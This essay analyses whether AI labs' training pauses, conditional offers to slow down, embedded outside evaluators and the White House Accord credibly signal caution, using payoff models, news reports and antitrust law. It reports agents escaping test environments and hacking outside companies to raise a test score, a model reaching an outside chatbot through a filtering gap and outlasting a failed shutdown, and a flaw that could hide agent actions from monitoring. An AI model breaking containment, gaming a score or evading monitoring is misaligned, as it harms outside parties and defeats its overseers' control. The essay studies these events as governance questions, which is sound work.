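In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, escaped a closed testing environment. They hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules.

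OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had responded by stopping RL on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, a date OpenAI gave the following month in *Path to Astra*.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. A competitor might take this continuing, or installment, cost as a sign of seriousness, but a racing company would pay about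 the same and would also want to stop its agents from breaking into another company.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its prospectus described four models that got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters report, says an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments. According to Fortune (2026), it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

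Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that these pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### OpenAI's September pause has ended

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI used a gap in network filtering to consult an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) ("OpenAI strengthens the isolation of its AIs after improper internet access") reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown meant to stop the run failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

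OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported at the time. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, which together let them escape and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL and internal inference on 1 October, after making repairs.

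OpenAI judged for itself that the repairs were sufficient. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

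OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A competitor that had stopped its own training in response to the September pause, and was waiting to see what OpenAI did next, could have paused alone for three weeks. That is the worst outcome in the payoffs used at the start, so even a cautious competitor has reason not to match a pause that can end without notice.

The public learned through the press that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. How much OpenAI gave up is unclear. It had begun releasing the first Astra less than four weeks earlier, and customers might not want a model that goes beyond its instructions. In late October Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost little more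 than one version of a product.

### Repair or restraint

Almost any company would stop the work that let agents escape, because carrying on risks lawsuits, regulation and damage to its own systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor puts the chance of OpenAI being cautious at 0.4, and that a cautious company would pause after such an incident with probability 0.95 and a racing one with probability 0.85. Seeing the pause raises the competitor's estimate only to 0.43, while seeing OpenAI carry on would have lowered it to 0.18.

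A pause without an incident is stronger evidence of caution than a pause after one, at least if outsiders can confirm it. If a cautious company would pause like this with probability 0.3 and a racing one with probability 0.05, the pause raises the competitor's estimate that the company is cautious from 0.4 to 0.8. That is above the two-thirds the competitor needs before restraint becomes its better choice.

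A pause after an incident can still carry some information if it lasts longer than the repairs. OpenAI restarted 11 days after the September incident, as soon as it considered its protections sufficient. In November it called this a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That may well be true, but a company of either type would have had to make the repairs. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run in August is slightly better evidence, because the company could perhaps have restarted the run sooner with fewer precautions.

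### What Anthropic disclosed in October and November

Anthropic first disclosed its delay to investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The company said it had put back the start of pretraining for a new base model by over a month to protect model weights and intellectual property against theft, NDTV reported. The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, alongside a warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

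Some newspapers described this as a pause in training already under way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), for example, says Anthropic wanted better protection "before continuing the training process". Amodei later said the run was originally due to start in November. If he meant the same delay, which seems likely, the run had not yet begun in October.

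Amodei announced the delay to a wider public on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, "at least six weeks" late, mainly so that Anthropic could better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). Amodei wrote that the company had acted without any incident or credible concern that one had occurred, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

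Anthropic stopped only the pretraining of its next model. It kept selling its existing models and continued its other research, including work on the data and RL environments for later training. Amodei did not intend to stop for good. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

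Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the pretraining, RL and inference teams. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people is about 2 percent of its staff. The percentage must be higher among the people who build its models, and they are the ones a company in a race would least want to take off that work.

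Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Amodei said other companies were finding flaws on a similar scale now that AI could search for them. So the delay was also partly for repairs, although no incident had occurred.

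Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better identify misuse. The release pause is easier to observe than the training delay because customers will notice if a new model appears.

### The 14-day wait

The essay also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research intended to make future models more capable. Work on safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

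The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If building a model takes $L$ days and the developer then waits $w$ days before using it to build the next, it can complete at most

$$\frac{365}{L+w}$$

generations a year. With an invented building time of 100 days, a 14-day wait reduces this from 3.7 to 3.2. If AI cut the building time to 20 days, the same wait would reduce it from 18 to 11, and a 60-day wait would reduce it to fewer than five. The rule therefore costs little while progress depends mostly on people and more as the loop speeds up. It slows the loop less than the formula implies, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

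The rule looks promising as a signal because it mainly burdens a company that relies on its newest model for research, as Anthropic does. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. That makes even a short wait a stronger signal, but also gives Anthropic a strong reason to define safety research broadly.

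The Tech Trenches blogger focuses on that exemption and finds nothing in the essay about anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and some research, such as getting a model to follow instructions, could count as either. Amodei says an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but until one does, competitors have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

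### What the delay could tell a rival

Amodei was addressing several receivers at once. In a post on X reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said he was describing Anthropic's steps in the hope that they would be useful to others. But much of his essay was about legislation, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Lawmakers need to know whether Anthropic means its proposals. The essay is less helpful to competitors, who need to know whether Anthropic will use their restraint to get ahead.

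The delay's effect on Anthropic is hard to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because he considers the gaps between American frontier developers narrow. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. The delay could also reduce revenue, since models less than six months old accounted for more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it has to pay whether or not it uses them for pretraining.

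Anthropic could still use its chips during the delay, however. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks refining them, which would make the delay an ordinary gap between two stages of work. Anthropic may also have lost less ground by waiting because its main competitor, OpenAI, had just had to stop. Another commenter suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much, though its two halts to RL total 25 days, a little over half of six weeks.

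A company that cared only about winning the race might also have delayed training, particularly to protect its model weights from theft, the reason given in the prospectus. Stolen weights would let a competitor catch up without paying for the training, so such a company could rationally accept a six-week delay to avoid losing a year's lead. Waiting for better alignment is stronger evidence that a company cares about more than winning, since the benefits of a better-aligned model go partly to everyone else. Anthropic gave this reason in November, but reports of the prospectus mention only theft.

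Moving senior staff indefinitely probably distinguishes companies that are racing from those that aren't better than the six-week pause does. A racing company can make up some of a short delay by working faster afterwards, but this is harder if it no longer has the people who would do the work. Competitors may eventually hear about such moves from recruits and former colleagues.

### The criticisms and how well they hold up

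The most basic objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also appeared before November, so Anthropic did not invent the delay after the fact to support the essay.

Legal risk gives the claim only limited support. American law lets investors sue over material false statements in a prospectus, but generally only if they lost money. If Anthropic had secretly trained its model on schedule, its shareholders might have gained. The lie would have done the most harm to competitors who slowed down in response, and securities law was not written to protect them. Anthropic would still have risked a scandal and a fall in its share price if the truth came out, so the liability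 lends the claim some support. It applies most clearly to the delay of more than a month, and much less to the 14-day rule or the promise about alignment, which came later.

Commenters under StanislavKrym's post give two other reasons to believe Amodei. One thinks an employee would expose a public lie on this scale. Another argues that Anthropic would be throwing away trust for a very minor gain, and would be more likely to cheat when it was within a few months of superintelligence. The second argument is a reason to think this pause is honest, but it also suggests that a competitor could infer little from Anthropic's good conduct now about whether it would honor a pause close to superintelligence, when one would matter most.

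Anthropic also decides when to resume. Amodei named January, which gives outsiders a date to ask about, but he did not say what level of security or alignment would be good enough. If the date were fixed and had no conditions attached, Anthropic might resume before it was ready. It could have published conditions along with the date and had someone else judge whether it had met them.

Critics can also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are consistent with the delay, because the company had trained the models earlier. Any sales lost by starting pretraining late will come in 2027, so Anthropic gave up very little revenue in 2026. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz objects more broadly that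 Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to raise standards, and so encourages others to race too.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening on 30 November, but this is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay inexpensive. They had been able to read about it for five weeks, so the price may already have reflected most of the cost. The index provider MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which obliged some funds to buy. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption could also have excited investors, although the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

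Even a rise caused by the essay would not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Investors might have valued better security or expected the proposed rules to burden smaller competitors. Either would reduce the announcement's net cost to Anthropic and so make it less informative. The company had another reason to want good publicity that month. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's offices on the day trading began.

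### What Google and OpenAI did

Google did not visibly slow down. According to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. All four came out before Amodei's essay, so they cannot be a reaction to it, but Neon came out more than three weeks after the prospectus. Releases lag training, however, so if Google had cut back its training in response to the prospectus, customers might not have noticed until 2027.

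OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

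The two companies were now saying similar things, but the timing makes it unlikely that one was responding to the other. OpenAI proposed standards and did not offer a new pause to match Anthropic's. Tech Trenches notes that the post contains no numerical threshold, timeline or body to enforce the limits. The post is mostly cheap talk, with one possible exception.

OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ words or word fragments a probability of $p_i$, its perplexity is

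$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Publishing its perplexity figures puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because they give competitors an idea of how far it has got. The figures might also help outsiders check a pause in pretraining, because perplexity should stop falling while no new model is in training. But OpenAI would produce the figures itself and could leave out a model it wanted to hide. The figures may also miss improvements from RL.

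According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also said in the post that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic had disclosed its delay in a public prospectus five weeks earlier, but this had not removed OpenAI's uncertainty.

### Making a pause easier to believe

An advance announcement would help most with the missing date. If Anthropic had said in September that pretraining would begin on a particular day in November, outsiders could have measured the delay against that plan. Announcing a pause and its conditions in advance would also give competitors time to respond before it ended, and breaking the conditions would damage the company's reputation somewhat. A company that did not want to reveal its schedule could give an auditor a dated copy and let the auditor publish it later.

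Records of computing use would show whether the pause changed anything or was just a natural gap. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, so the records should show whether those chips stood idle, served customers or trained something else. The records would have to cover all the company's computing, including what it rents, because a company that was still racing could otherwise move the run to another data centre.

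Someone from outside would have to examine both the plan and the records. According to Tech Trenches, METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so its access ended just before November, when pretraining should have begun. An outside reviewer would have needed to stay until January, with permission to report whether the run had started and which work had continued. In METR's report on the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a reviewer needs the right to publish as well as access.

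The earlier example shows how much confirmation could matter. It assumed that a racing company would pause without an incident only 5 percent of the time, so a pause raised the competitor's estimate from 0.4 to 0.8. If a racing company can announce a pause and quietly carry on, it might do so 20 percent of the time. The announcement would then raise the estimate only to 0.5, and the competitor would keep racing. A witness who could expose a false announcement would bring the 20 percent back towards 5, and an honest company would face little more than some inconvenience and loss of secrecy.

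## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

Anthropic's six-week delay left it exposed to any competitor that kept going. A conditional commitment, a promise to act if specified others act too, removes that danger. In the payoffs used at the start, a developer that slows down alone gets 0, but one that slows down only when its rival does always avoids that outcome. Even a cautious developer that is much less than two-thirds sure its rival will slow down can therefore make the offer.

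For the same reason, the sender loses nothing by making the offer. If nobody accepts, it keeps racing and gets the payoff of 2 it would have got anyway.

An offer to slow down if rivals do the same reveals less about the sender than it seems to, and its terms matter more than the fact that a company made it. Both types of company get 4 from joint restraint and 2 from a joint race, so a racing company would also want the bargain if inspectors could enforce it. An enforceable offer rules out only a company that prefers a joint race to joint restraint, perhaps because it expects to win. A company that valued a joint race at 4.5, for example, would not risk having its offer accepted. Without enforcement, a racing company can make the offer, wait for its rival to slow down, and keep racing for a payoff of 5.

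### The 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out what such terms might look like. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
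4. The developer investigates, contains the model and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

During a pause, companies would also stop releasing similar models and publishing related research, and would restrict access to similar models already in use. They could not restrict access to models anyone can download, so participants would have to stop making frontier models downloadable.

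The paper describes four versions of the scheme:

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who decides when to resume | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Developers can run the tests so that their models pass |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
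| Legal requirement | Fines and a regulator's powers | The regulator | Legislation is less likely than an agreement |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept. They leave open what counts as failing a test and which models are "similar", and a company that wants to keep training could dispute either. They also expect the other developers to want to resume before the developer whose model failed does.

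A company that has fallen behind might want a pause so that it can catch up. Its offer to pause is therefore weaker evidence of caution than the same offer from the leader, which could lose its lead.

### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

In an essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes this as a market leader saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products.

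The wording is weaker than a promise, because "we expect that we would" is a forecast, and Anthropic would not break its word if the forecast proved wrong. The essay also says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the quoted offer specifies none of these and doesn't name the developers that would have to join. Elsewhere the essay calls for several well-resourced labs in several countries to take part, so one lab's refusal, whether in Beijing or California, could leave Anthropic free to continue.

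Still, the offer addresses a problem that caused an earlier appeal to fail. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

### Three steps and four replies

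Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He proposed three steps:

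1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did.

The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. He called the evaluators a "great idea", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. This is the clearest case so far of one frontier company responding to another's signal with its own promise.

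The other replies required no sacrifice. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not commit him to any policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which mentions no commitment from him. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If so, Google and xAI would lose less from a slowdown than the two leaders would, so their support is weaker evidence.

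Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered no praise until the White House Accord later that month. He welcomed its controls and audits, which do not require anyone to slow down.

### Will one rival always refuse?

A sceptic can say that a company making a pledge like Anthropic's in June will never have to keep it. If five rivals must all join, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, all five will join only 33 percent of the time. With ten rivals, the figure falls to 11 percent. A company racing its rivals could even choose a condition it knows will fail and get credit for the offer.

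Alberto reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

But the objection assumes that every rival must join. If any four of the five rivals were enough, the chance of meeting the condition would rise from 33 to 74 percent. The sender would then have to accept that one competitor was still racing, which is tolerable if that competitor is far behind but reckless if it is close. A company could also promise a delay that grew with the number of rivals that joined, so that one refusal would shorten the pause without cancelling it.

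Amodei's second step relaxes the condition in this way, since companies in democratic countries could take it without China. But he rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A modest slowdown among American companies is therefore the offer he could most plausibly keep.

The objection is strong against the June wording but weaker against the September essay, because Anthropic could be held to the first step even if every rival refused. A company that means its conditional offer has reason to make the condition easier to meet, for instance by paying for verification or asking the government to remove legal obstacles, while a company that is bluffing would prefer the obstacles to remain.

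### What the embedded evaluators were allowed to see

Amodei said the evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raised doubts. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work itself and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should assess it. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on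 independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it still has an interest in protecting its joint business with Anthropic.

METR is a better test of the pledge. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members hardware, desks and internal access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

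OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge.

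| | Promised in September | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Began in October | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Like an employee's | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, without the company's Slack messages |
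| Task | Check safety practices and commitments, incidents and training | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions about alignment and monitoring |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Depends on the assessor; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. This is OpenAI's most serious omission (third row). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which is a real safeguard but a poor substitute for publishing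 the evidence.

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, says he asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised access. He writes that nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his account.

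Anthropic has also fallen short, though by less. Its arrangements with other evaluators are more limited, and those on the lowest of its three access tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Mowshowitz thinks neither company gives full employee-like access, because the need to protect intellectual property makes it burdensome even for a company with nothing else to hide.

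### Why an outsider costs a racing company more

Both types of company bear that expense, but a racing company also risks an evaluator exposing something it wants to hide from its rivals, such as a training run it has promised not to start.

In the payoffs used earlier, winning a rival's trust is worth 2 to a cautious company and 3 to a racing one. Suppose that admitting evaluators costs any company 1.5 in staff time and lost secrecy, and that exposure would cost the racing company another 8. If the chance of exposure is $q$, the racing company stays away when

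$$1.5 + 8q > 3,$$

or when $q$ is above about 19 percent. With an even chance of exposure, admitting evaluators would cost it 5.5, and only the cautious company would do so.

If the company can choose which training run the evaluators examine and withhold some of their findings, the chance of exposure may fall. At a 15 percent chance, the racing company's cost drops to 2.7, and it admits the evaluators too. A narrow scope can therefore cost an honest company nearly as much as a broad one while proving much less.

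Evaluators also need a specific promise to check a company's behaviour against. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration probably came from AI itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's estimate that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and publishing it counts in the company's favour. But it did not show that Anthropic had broken a promise, because the company had never promised to stay below any particular speed.

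Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that that report came from an earlier review, separate from the embedded team, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the report's heavy redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap. That reason is plausible, but a company that was racing would give it too.

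### Which joint pauses American law allows

Antitrust law could make it hard for two companies to agree to stop, even if they trusted each other completely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds per se, without asking whether they did any good. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

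Felstead applies this to the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. A company that decides on its own to pause, even under public pressure, runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor. A formal pausing agreement runs a high risk of being treated as illegal per se. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but a court might still see a joint restraint behind them because one company's failed test would stop another's product. Alaga and Schuett had hoped that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts.

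A good motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that guards against catastrophe. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which a supportive federal government cannot block.

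The features that would make a pause believable also increase the legal risk, because notifying rivals, verifying compliance and punishing defectors are all evidence of an agreement. Altman is right that OpenAI needs no exemption to admit evaluators or to slow down alone, but it may need one to make a binding promise to Anthropic.

Governments could reduce the risk without giving AI companies a general licence to collude. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants the new guidance to specify when a safety pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Congress could solve more of the problem by requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because developers would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely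 to happen soon.

Until then, the law makes conditional offers even easier to make insincerely. A company that wants to keep racing can offer a joint pause knowing that its lawyers will probably forbid it. It gives up that excuse if it publicly asks for a narrow exemption, with enough detail for regulators to answer.

### The White House Accord

The companies did sign a joint agreement with the president on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text and lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models, make an internal team responsible for checking the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

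The accord is voluntary and creates no new law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. It also sets no limit on speed and does not require other companies to stop when one fails a test. It is closest to Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version, which they liked least. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a small step towards a mutual auditor, but its job at each is to assess and report, not to trigger a pause at the other.

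On 3 December, officials and company representatives set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for putting its controls in place, including those that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

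Hiring an auditor will reveal little about Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have evaluators. It would reveal more about the other four companies, provided they publish the auditor's scope and its right to report. A missed deadline would be hard to interpret, because negotiating with a demanding auditor may take longer than hiring a friendly, undemanding one.

Announcing a process takes little effort and commits a company to almost nothing, so a company that failed to do it would look disorganised or unwilling. The January standards will be more informative if they are published, because outsiders could then compare the six companies and check their later conduct against the text. If the standards stay private, meeting the deadline shows only that a document exists.

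A board meeting is easy to hold, but it would become informative if a committee found a fault and delayed a product because of it. Missing that date would not even break a promise, given the wording. All these steps are so easy, and so well spaced, that a racing company would take most of them, so failing to take one would generally reveal more than taking it.

### Could a few leaders simply agree?

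Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that coordinating a pause has to be so hard. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she observes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would stop them from meeting and agreeing to pause together. She notes that they are rich, powerful and clever, and that one was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances. She thinks they could work out the details of verification and win over the other people they needed. She suggests they could also contact China's leader and offer him something he wants.

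Events in September gave her argument some support, since what leaders wanted and could order happened quickly. All four men publicly endorsed pacing within days, five months after her post, and Anthropic had METR's staff at work about five weeks after Amodei promised access.

The best reply is that the four may not want the same thing. Each could sincerely prefer a slowdown but insist on terms that preserve or improve his own position, and a company with a lead will disagree with those behind it about when to pause. In that case the obstacle is a conflict of interest, which a meeting would reveal but might not resolve. OpenAI's retreat from employee-like access also suggests that interests are the obstacle, since Altman could have granted it without anyone else's consent. The four also cannot bind Meta or a Chinese lab, or make an agreement to pause lawful by themselves.

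Grace could reasonably answer that nobody has reported a serious attempt, so nobody knows which of these obstacles would prevent an agreement. The executives could find out with modest effort by drafting a specific slowdown agreement, with dates and an auditor, and asking the Justice Department whether they may sign it.

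## Employees and researchers: open letters, resignations and work-stoppage pledges

Employees of AI companies and academics who study AI can show how dangerous they think the technology is, and employees can also describe what they have seen at work or stop working. Unlike a chief executive, they cannot order a training run to stop, so they cannot credibly promise a rival that an AI company will restrain itself. They mostly address lawmakers, the public and colleagues elsewhere in the industry.

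*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, suggests that the public may underestimate the danger of AI because those who know the technology best keep working on it. But staying in the job is not reliable evidence that a researcher thinks the danger is small. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Outsiders therefore need some other act to tell which researchers are worried.

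| Act | What the person gives up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter the employer supports | Almost nothing | The name |
| Contradicting the employer in public | Goodwill, perhaps the job | The words and the person's position |
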